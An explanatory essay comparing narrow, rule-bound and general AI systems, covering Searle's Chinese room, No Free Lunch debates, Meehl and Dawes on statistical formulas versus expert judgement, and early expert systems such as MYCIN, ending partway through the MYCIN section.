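# Narrow and General AI Systems: When Fixed Rules Do Better and When They Fail Badly

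## What weak, narrow and rule-bound mean, and how the trade-off works

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of related tasks, such as scoring loan applications, playing chess or flagging suspicious card payments. A general AI system, such as the large language models behind current chatbots, can take on many tasks, including some its builders never had in mind. Engineers can test a narrow system on its one task before anyone relies on it, and on that task it is often cheaper and more accurate than a broader system. But it runs into trouble in situations its designers did not foresee. A general system may still respond sensibly in those situations, as a person might, but nobody can list in advance everything else it might do.

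Staff at a hospital, an airline or a benefits office have to decide whether a fixed procedure should settle a case or whether somebody should look at it. AI systems can be weak or strong, narrow or general, and rule-bound or learned. These are three separate distinctions, and a system's place on one does not determine its place on the others. Writers make the choice harder to discuss when they use "weak", "narrow" and "rule-bound" interchangeably, and do the same with "strong", "general" and "learned".

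### Minds, scope and construction

Weak and strong AI are terms from the philosophy of mind. Searle used them in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) for two claims about how computer programs relate to thought. The weak claim is that a program is a tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state a hypothesis exactly and test it. He later compared this use of programs to computer models of the weather (quoted in course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library). The strong claim is that a computer with the right program is itself a mind and literally understands things.

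Searle did not object to the weak claim, but he attacked the strong one with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by shape. His answers match those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Some researchers replied that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he still would not understand Chinese.

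Popular usage has since turned "weak AI" into another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" into another name for general AI. This is a mistake, because people made the strong claim even for the very narrow system Searle was discussing. That program, by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant. Given a story in which a customer stormed out when his hamburger arrived burnt, it could answer that he had not eaten it. Conversely, the man in the room would understand nothing however many subjects his rules covered. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system can leave open whether it has a mind, since the answers from the room are the same either way.

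"Narrow" and "general" describe how many tasks a system can take on. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, using the terms "task-specific" and "general-purpose". They cite the European Union's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". How wide that range must be is a matter of degree. If a company trains a general model further for a single job, Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose, because it still relies on the broad internal representation that the original training produced.

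The terms "rule-bound" and "learned" describe how a system is built. A rule-bound system follows explicit instructions that people set in advance, while a learned system gets its behaviour from being fitted to data. Wang and colleagues report that developers build task-specific AI almost exclusively by supervised learning, in which they collect past cases with known outcomes, fit a model that reproduces those outcomes, and hope that it will predict new ones. So most of the narrow systems that regulators now deal with are learned rather than rule-bound.

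### A thermostat, a chess engine, a credit score and an agent

A household thermostat is narrow and rule-bound. It switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. But the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, which is a strong-AI claim about a very narrow machine. Searle responded that a theory with that consequence is false.

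Chess engines are just as narrow, but their construction has moved from rules towards learning. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, and learning played no large part in it, according to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Later programs still played only chess, but they learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

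A credit-scoring model is usually narrow and learned, but it would be narrow and rule-bound if a lender wrote the points table by hand. Applicants would see little difference, because a fitted model also applies the same arithmetic to everybody until somebody refits it. In Searle's terms, the model is neither weak nor strong AI, because nobody presents it as a way to study thought or claims that it thinks.

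In a language-model agent, a language model chooses one action after another and uses software tools to carry them out. Such an agent is general and learned. Companies often put the model inside a fixed sequence of hand-written steps, so one product can combine learned and rule-bound parts. The clearest example of the remaining combination, general and rule-bound, is Searle's imagined room, which has rules good enough for any question, but nobody has written such rules.

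### What happens at the edge

A system's operating domain is the range of conditions it was designed and tested for. An outside case is a situation beyond that range. For example, a lender might build a credit model from ten years of records on salaried borrowers in a steady economy. The model's operating domain covers salaried applicants in a steady economy, so a borrower whose whole industry the government has just shut down is an outside case.

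Brittleness is a sudden large loss of performance when conditions leave the operating domain. Some systems get worse gradually instead. A common cause is the proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the thing it is meant to track. The invented lender uses recorded missed payments as a proxy for whether a borrower can repay. Suppose the government grants all borrowers a payment holiday. The records then show no missed payments, and the model gives a borrower in serious distress the same score as a reliable one. Every number looks ordinary, so a check for strange inputs would not catch the problem.

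The fallback is what happens when the system stops deciding for itself. It may stop safely, as when a machine cuts its own power, or hand over to a person. Something has to trigger the fallback, and the payment holiday would not have done so.

Narrow systems are also easier to test, for three reasons given by Wang and colleagues. The system has a stated task, so the target of the test is obvious. Evaluators can define the range of inputs and cover it properly. Different evaluators who use the same data and measures can also reproduce each other's results. The usual method is to hold back some past cases from training and compare the model's predictions with what happened. For general systems, evaluators rely on collections of test questions about broad abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues say the link between those scores and performance on real tasks is often quite tenuous.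 A narrow system's test results, however, apply only to the defined range of inputs and give no information about cases outside it.

### The trade-off in numbers

One formula holds the main quantities together:

expected loss per case = (1 − p) · e_in · c_in + p · e_out · c_out

Here p is the share of cases outside the operating domain, e_in and e_out are the error rates inside and outside it, and c_in and c_out are the costs of one error in each. Both calculations use the narrow system's operating domain, so that the two systems are compared on the same cases.

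The following figures are invented. The narrow system errs in 0.1% of inside cases and 50% of outside cases. The general system errs in 1% and 5%. Every error costs 1 unit. If 1% of 10,000 cases fall outside, the narrow system makes about 60 errors and the general system about 104. If 5% fall outside, the narrow system makes about 260 and the general system 120. Somewhere between, the order flips. To find the point, set the two losses equal:

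p / (1 − p) = (general system's extra loss inside) / (narrow system's extra loss outside)

The general system loses 0.009 more per inside case and the narrow system loses 0.45 more per outside case. The ratio is 0.02, which puts the limit just under 2%. Below that share of outside cases the narrow system is the better choice. The same calculation gives the other limits:

| Invented situation | Narrow system does better while p is below |
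|---|---|
| All errors cost the same | 2% |
| An outside error costs ten times as much | 0.2% |
| All errors cost the same; the narrow system recognises 90% of outside cases and hands them over at 0.02 each | 33% |
| The same, but it also hands over 10% of inside cases by mistake | 28% |
| The same 90% detector on both systems, no false alarms | 17% |
| The same detector on both, and an outside error costs ten times as much | 2% |

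Recognising outside cases matters far more here than reducing errors on ordinary ones. If the narrow system made no errors on ordinary cases, the first limit would rise only from 2% to about 2.2%. Adding the detector raises it to 33%, because the system then declines to handle nine out of ten outside cases, although it handles the rest no better than before.

The 33% limit depends heavily on its assumptions. The detector misses a tenth of outside cases, and the narrow system gets half of those wrong, so it errs in 5% of all outside cases. This happens to equal the general system's rate, so counting outside errors more heavily doesn't change the limit. With a detector that catches only 80% of outside cases, the limit is 12% if inside and outside errors count equally, and 1.7% if outside errors count ten times as much. The comparison also gives the general system no detector, and adding the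 same one would halve the limit. Whether a general system can recognise the cases it will get wrong is an empirical question.

The example makes several other assumptions. The loss of 0.02 assigned to each handover has to cover the time of the person who takes over and that person's own mistakes, and it assumes that somebody competent is available at once. The example also treats the share p as known and constant. In practice, testers can estimate e_in from past cases, but p and e_out depend on situations that by definition few people have collected. The formula also averages over separate cases. A payment holiday pushes every borrower outside on the same day, and an organisation that could absorb the average loss over ten years may not survive that month.

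### The argument for specialisation

The example favours narrow systems if outside cases are rare or the system hands them over. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun, go much further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that the whole field should aim for specialisation and that general intelligence is a confused goal.

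They argue that humans look general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Human ability consists of skills that evolution sharpened for survival and a talent for learning related ones.

They then turn to machines and cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which, as they state it, rules out a single algorithm that works best on every problem. They restate it in terms of energy: a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They add that tasks trained together can interfere with one another (negative transfer), and that some large models already route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Planning across arbitrary environments is computationally intractable in the worst case, whereas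 an agent that restricts its environments can exploit their structure. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which dramatically improved predictions of protein shapes. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it recreated a specialist inside itself.

The paper's recommendation is milder than its title suggests. It favours AI systems that adapt and then specialise, with several specialists combined where a job needs them, and it does not call generality bad. It would measure an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, and a thermostat would score zero on that measure. The paper therefore lends little support to fixed rules.

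### How much No Free Lunch proves

The no-free-lunch theorem, on which that argument relies heavily, is a family of results that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a learner that guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. The three mornings have eight possible histories. There are 128 possible learning algorithms, because an algorithm has to fix a guess for each of the seven records it might face. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm therefore has an error rate of one half, whether it expects more of the same or the reverse.

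To predict anything, a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns that it holds before it sees the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 another number in that range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. The data alone therefore favour none of those values, although most people would guess that 0 goes to 0.

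The theorem does rule out a machine that learns everything equally well. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that any claim to general learning assumes some distribution of tasks, stated or not. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore have good grounds for using the theorem against definitions of AI that cover every computable task. But few people who build general systems need to cover that much. A system that handles most of the tasks in an office, a laboratory or a household would count as general in the ordinary sense, and the theorem does not rule it out.

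The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that specialists beat generalists, though people often cite it for this purpose, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes. All learners tie on the theorem's average, including specialists. A protein-folding program, averaged over every conceivable relation between a protein's sequence and its shape, would do no better than guessing. AlphaFold succeeds because real proteins follow particular regularities and its design suits them.

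The average in the No Free Lunch theorems gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including the vast majority in which the past holds no clue to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he offered it as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not show which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems that occur.

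In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure what real problems have in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern have low complexity, and random data, which have no pattern to exploit, have high complexity. Nearly all of the datasets that the theorem weights equally are random in this sense. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by even 100 bits is below one in 10^29, whereas real datasets can be compressed a great deal. The team also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still generalised from them to a degree that the team could prove mathematically.

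That result is evidence against the view that each domain needs its own kind of learner. It does not show that one system matches the best specialist in every domain, since a system can generalise on airline delays without being the best available predictor of them. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that a preference for simple patterns is still a bias that needs justifying. They show that experience cannot supply the first bias, because learning from past problems which bias works is itself a learning problem, to which the theorem also applies.

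A result about Solomonoff induction, an idealised general learner, makes the specialist's advantage more precise. Solomonoff induction considers all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. It can match any computable learner to within a constant, which may be large when the other learner is a specialised method that exploits background knowledge. If the general learner has access to existing information, another learner can beat it only to the extent that the other learner's code contains further information about the data. The specialist's lead therefore depends on information the general learner lacks, and it shrinks as the general learner gets that information. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and real general systems have limited data and computing time, so a specialist can keep its lead for longer than the theory suggests.

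Without the theorem, the case for specialisation rests on limited resources and empirical evidence. The energy available per task falls to zero only if the number of tasks is infinite. For a thousand tasks, the limit depends on how much the tasks share, because work on one may also help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks together can help. Negative transfer is a real problem, but a large model can handle it through internal routing while the user still deals with one general system. AlphaFold is a strong example of specialisation from a field with a clearly defined target.

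### The reply from Hassabis and Musk, and Sutton's history

LeCun had made the claim about human intelligence in public before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. On Hassabis's view, the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who report the reply, respond that people have neither kind of ability. They argue that even if the brain were such a machine in principle, finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible functions.

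Covering only a sliver of possible functions is less damaging than it sounds because, as with the theorem, most of those functions are noise that nobody would want to compute. The Carlsen example is stronger, because people care about chess and practice has not brought them near the machines. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory also has a weakness, since a pilot or a claims officer has neither. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis acknowledged the practical constraint that No Free Lunch puts on finite systems. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how broad a finite system can usefully be.

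Sutton's essay, which predates this debate, describes how researchers in one area of the field after another built their own knowledge into their programs, only for methods that used more computation to overtake them. Chess programs built on human understanding lost out to deep search in 1997, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning at a larger scale as computation gets cheaper.

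Most of Sutton's evidence concerns how systems are built, rather than whether general systems will replace narrow ones. A general method can produce a very narrow system, such as the 1997 winner, which could play only chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that with more computation, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still gain from concentrating on proteins. As they say, this is compatible with Sutton's position. The trend since 2019 supports them less, because the systems themselves have also broadened. Goldblum and colleagues describe how single neural architectures took over tasks that once had their own specialised programs.

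Someone choosing a system this year also has to use the computation available this year, and Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps over that period. His argument matters more for how long the choice will stay right. In the invented example, suppose more computation cut the general system's error rate on inside cases from 1% to 0.2% and changed nothing else. At equal costs and with no detector, the narrow system would then do better only if outside cases made up less than about 0.2% of all cases, down from 2%.

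## Simple formulas against expert judgement

People were comparing narrow systems with general ones before artificial intelligence was a field. The narrow system was a formula that added up a few facts about a person, and the general system was an expert, such as a psychiatrist or an admissions officer, who could take anything into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the evidence in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and concluded that the formula does at least as well as the expert. Most later studies have supported his conclusion.

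Meehl compared experts with formulas only under certain conditions, as Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. The expert and the formula must receive the same information. The formula can be any procedure that a computer could carry out, and Meehl called it actuarial if it relied on how often things had happened in the past. Clinical judgement is any informal process in the expert's head. Meehl thought that experts were still needed for open-ended questions and for some data collection, such as observing a patient's expression so that it can be scored.

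### How often each side won

The earliest study Meehl found came from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

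Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. The formula, with a cut-off at ten favourable factors, was right 86% of the time for the same prediction. When predicting a violation, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the formula was right 51% of the time. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in hard cases, but the formula gave a prediction for every man.

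Meehl discussed a dozen other studies in his book and kept collecting examples throughout his career. Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 studies and reported that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. The best-known summary of the evidence, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

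Recht reports that, of the 136 comparisons in that meta-analysis, the formula was clearly better in 46%, the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in 48%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis of 48 comparisons in 2006. Of these, 52% favoured the formula, 10% favoured the clinician and 38% were about even.

Experts did about as well as the formulas in roughly half of the comparisons, so it is an exaggeration to say that formulas beat experts. But matching an expert is still a good result for a method that takes a few seconds and needs no specialist. An organisation that used the formula everywhere would seldom have lost much accuracy on the kinds of question in these studies.

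### Formulas that nobody fitted to data

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that a formula can often do well even if no statistician has worked out the right weight for each predictor. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model proper if a statistical method such as regression had chosen the weights to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and improper if the weights came from somewhere else. The simplest improper model gives every predictor the same weight. The user first has to standardise the predictors, or put them on a common scale, because a test score in the hundreds would otherwise swamp a grade average between 0 and 4.

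In one example, Dawes tried to predict how highly the faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 psychology graduate students, using a test score, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although Dawes could use only 23 students for that figure because the committee had changed its scale. The correlation was 0.38 for a regression formula tested on students it had not been fitted to, and 0.48 for a formula that weighted the three measures equally.

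Dawes set this study beside others that he had reviewed with Bernard Corrigan:

| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, judged by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
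| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem and fixed only the signs, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. Even models with these weights matched or beat the average judge.

Regression beat equal weights only in distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per predictor. The Illinois grades data covered 90 students and ten predictors, or nine students per predictor. Dawes wrote that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor.

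The ellipse task shows that a formula can get the structure of a problem wrong and still predict well. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. A plain sum of size, eccentricity and greyness is the wrong formula, but its correlation with the true value was 0.97. The sum works because increasing any one quantity always raises the value, whatever the other two are. If a predictor helps up to a point and then harms, as body temperature does, a plain sum will fail unless somebody first recodes that predictor, for instance as distance from normal.

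Choosing and coding the predictors is therefore the expert's job, and Dawes thought that experts do it well. In one study he described, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them. (MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, took the more ambitious course of writing the experts' reasoning itself down as rules.)

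Equal weights can also settle a choice when no record of outcomes exists. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change their ammunition, and opponents said the new bullet would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to score the available bullets on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the aims, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way stopped an attacker more reliably than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. The weights mattered less than the scoring, because any weighting would have picked one of only eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and harm.

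### Why the formula does well

A formula always gives the same record the same score, while an expert's judgement can shift with the previous case or an irrelevant detail. To test how much this matters, researchers have fitted a linear model to an expert's own past judgements and used the model in place of the expert, a method Dawes called bootstrapping. In one study, the models predicted better than the experts they were based on for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists, and in another they did so for every judge. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers had to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and their models were right about 72%. A later reanalysis rescaled the financial ratios and reversed the result, with 72% of the models beating their officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified about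 80% of the firms correctly.

Dawes's random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the experts' sense of how much each factor should count added little. Most of the models' gain over the experts came from using sensible predictors with the right signs and applying them consistently.

Recht argues that the formula's advantage follows almost by definition from the way the contest is scored. If predictions are scored by average accuracy, the best anyone can do for each group of cases with identical records is to predict the more common outcome every time. In an invented group of 100 prisoners with identical records, 70 will keep to their parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who predicts success for 70 and failure for 30, with no information beyond the records, is right about 58 times. The best method for the whole population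 is therefore a table of the more common outcome in each group, which is a formula.

That argument shows only that some formula is the best predictor from the recorded data. The formula a hospital actually has may be a bad one, because it was estimated from a limited number of past cases, and future cases may differ from them. The meta-analyses are evidence that real formulas are usually good enough.

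Some psychologists objected to using group statistics to score individuals. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine by pointing out that doctors also choose treatments based on what happened to earlier patients. If every patient were unique, the doctor's experience would be as useless as the statistician's table. Hill's reply is convincing for ordinary cases, but less so for a patient with an unusual feature that matters and that the table leaves out.

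### Bias and variance

Equal weights can beat fitted weights because a formula can go wrong in two ways. For a method that predicts a number, the average error on new cases splits into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain if the method's predictions were averaged over many possible samples of past cases. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can explain using the available predictors. A model with more parameters to fit usually has less bias and more variance.

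An invented example has three uncorrelated, standardised predictors with true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and noise of 0.65. Fixing all three weights in advance at 0.3 makes the first too low by 0.2 and the third too high by 0.2, so the squared bias, averaged over cases, is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The variance is zero because no data went into the weights. The expected squared error is therefore 0.65 + 0.08 = 0.73.

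Regression has no bias here, but it has to estimate three weights. If the predictors follow a bell curve, its variance with n past cases is 0.65 × 3 / (n − 4).

| Past cases | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 54 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 104 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Regression overtakes equal weights at about 28 cases, or nine per predictor. If the true weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with the noise raised to 0.71 to keep the total variation the same, regression would need about 110 cases, or 37 per predictor. Dawes's figure of 15 or 20 per predictor lies between the two. The example slightly favours equal weights because it uses the best common weight, 0.3, which somebody would have to guess in practice. The guess doesn't matter for ranking applicants, since any positive common weight puts them in the same order.

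Using equal weights loses little accuracy, even with unlimited data. In the first version of the example, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.52 with the outcome, and the best possible weights reach 0.59. Dawes called this a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions.

An expert's inconsistency adds to the same sum. Suppose an expert knew the three true weights exactly, but her judgements varied around the correct prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3. This variation would add 0.3² = 0.09 to her error, slightly more than the 0.08 that equal weights add through bias. More past cases would reduce the regression's variance but would not by themselves make her judgements more consistent.

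### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero, but the table still gives 90%.

The table works only if nothing outside its columns matters much, which is true on most Fridays. The broken leg makes this Friday an outside case and, as with the payment holiday, no check on the inputs would reveal it. The only fallback is a person who happens to know about the injury and has the authority to overrule the table. Adding a column for broken legs would fix this case, but not a Friday when the professor is in jail or the cinema has burnt down. Each such event is too rare for a statistician to estimate its weight from past cases.

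Standard comparisons of experts and formulas provide little evidence about how well experts use facts that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, because researchers designed them to give both sides the same information, which leaves the expert unaware of those facts too. Dawes wrote that he could find no study in which clinical judgement beat statistical prediction when both used the same codable variables.

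Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice something unusual that a formula misses. But he insisted that once the clinician has made a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially", by counting how often such predictions turn out right. A clinician who sees an exception in every third patient will catch all the real exceptions but still do harm by overriding the formula when it is right.

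### When experts may overrule the formula

An expert who overrides a formula can do worse than the formula alone, even if she spots most of the real broken legs, because she also sees some that aren't there. In an invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, ten cases contain a real broken leg that makes the formula wrong, and the formula is right in 90% of the other 990. The expert spots nine of the ten broken legs and corrects those predictions. She also mistakenly sees a broken leg in 50 of the ordinary cases. The formula was right in 45 of those and wrong in five, so reversing its predictions loses 40 correct answers on balance. Overall, she makes 31 more errors than the formula would have made.

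She would break even at about 11 false sightings, which is just over 1% of the ordinary cases. Two changes would give her more room:

- If the formula were right only 60% of the time, each false sighting would cost less, and she could afford 45 of them.
- If missing a real broken leg cost ten times as much as an ordinary error, as the expected-loss formula allows, she could afford about 112.

Overruling the formula therefore makes most sense where it is weak or where missing an exception would be a disaster. Many formulas in this literature are weak. A dean told Dawes that the correlations for graduate admissions were about 0.4 for the formula and 0.2 for the committee, and objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that the dean had no reason to think anybody could predict the rest.

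The bootstrapping studies give some indirect evidence on whether experts' exceptions improve their predictions. A linear model of a judge keeps the judge's usual policy and removes every departure from it, including both slips and deliberate exceptions for particular combinations of facts. Removing them all improved the predictions of 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists, so their departures did more harm than good. However, these judges saw only test profiles, which would not show a fact such as a broken leg. The result is therefore evidence against experts who reinterpret the formula's own data, but much weaker evidence against a nurse who has learned something that was never in the data.

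Experts have little chance to discover their own mistaken judgements. Dawes pointed out that people remember the striking case in which a formula's prediction was wrong and forget the many in which it was right. Some judgements also help bring about the outcome they predict. A waiter who expects a poor tip may serve the table less attentively and then get one. An admissions officer sees the chosen students succeed, partly because the programme was good for them, and never sees how the rejected ones would have done. Dawes suggested that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and count how many turn out to be right.

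A formula's mistakes are easy to see. A formula for telling neurosis from psychosis had outperformed every clinician who tried the same task, yet the veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using it because it made obvious errors. Some of those errors may well have come from rare but decisive facts that the formula didn't include. The hospital needed to know whether its staff would make fewer errors in total without the formula, and the research suggested that they would make more.

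A compromise is to let the formula handle most cases and leave the rest to people. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear model to screen applicants and then let a committee choose among those above a cut-off. This limits the damage the committee can do, but it also prevents the committee from catching exceptions among the rejected applicants. If an applicant falls below the cut-off because their grades collapsed during a serious illness, nobody on the committee reads the file. Recht also warns that algorithmic systems erode expertise and tire the people who use them. If he is right, people get worse at noticing exceptions the longer the formula does the routine work.

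### Where language models come in

Meehl's contest required machine-readable data, which used to exclude most of what a doctor knows. Recht notes that Meehl, looking back in 1986, described machines as barely able to recognise printed characters. Hospitals now keep detailed electronic records that large language models can process. If a nurse types that the patient fell on the stairs this morning, the software may now receive that fact even though no column exists for it.

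A hospital could use a language model to read the notes and fill in a fixed list of predictors, which a small formula then adds up. This follows the division of labour Dawes recommended, with the model doing the coding that people used to do. Alternatively, the model could read the whole record and state the risk directly. It would then take the clinician's place in Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas, and its results should be counted too, as Meehl demanded.

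The usual small models for such records are logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Both must be trained on labelled cases, meaning past patients whose outcomes are known. A language model can give an answer without any local cases because it uses what it learned in its original training. Comparing bias and variance suggests which should predict better. In the first invented example above, suppose a language model's predictions add a steady 0.05 to the squared error. Regression would do worse than the language model up to about 43 past cases and better after that. The language model's advantage should therefore be greatest for rare diseases and new clinics, and should shrink as a hospital records more of its own patients' outcomes.

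Equal weights don't require labelled cases either, only knowledge of whether each predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome. A language model may beat a regression fitted to 20 patients only because the regression's weights are unstable. A fair test would also include the equally weighted sum, which does better than regression at that sample size in the example and takes almost no computation.

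If a language model reads the doctors' notes while a formula uses only the numerical columns, the language model may predict better only because it has more information. Meehl separated the kind of data from the method of combining it for this reason. Testers can do the same by having the language model extract facts from the notes and giving those facts to the formula too. If the formula then predicts as well as the language model, the hospital can keep the formula and use the language model to extract facts from the notes.

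Even then, the language model may keep some advantage, because nobody can list in advance every fact worth extracting. This is the broken-leg problem again, and for software as for people, the harm from mistakenly overruling the formula can outweigh the benefit of catching the exceptions. A long record contains many striking details that don't affect the outcome. In the invented case of 1,000 predictions, a language model that caught all ten broken legs would still do worse than the formula if it reversed 13 ordinary predictions by mistake.

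## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

With a clinical formula, an expert chooses the predictors and simple arithmetic combines them. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University tried to capture more of the expert's reasoning by writing rules for how specialists get from one fact to the next. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It is one of the best-known expert systems, programs that try to match a specialist's performance in a single field.

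*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes an expert system as having two main parts. The knowledge base contains facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them. MYCIN's engine was separate from its medical rules, so the Stanford group could reuse it with other rules to give advice on electronics or tax. Each resulting system was still narrow because it had only the rules people had written for its subject.

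### How MYCIN reached its advice

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives a typical rule: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500.

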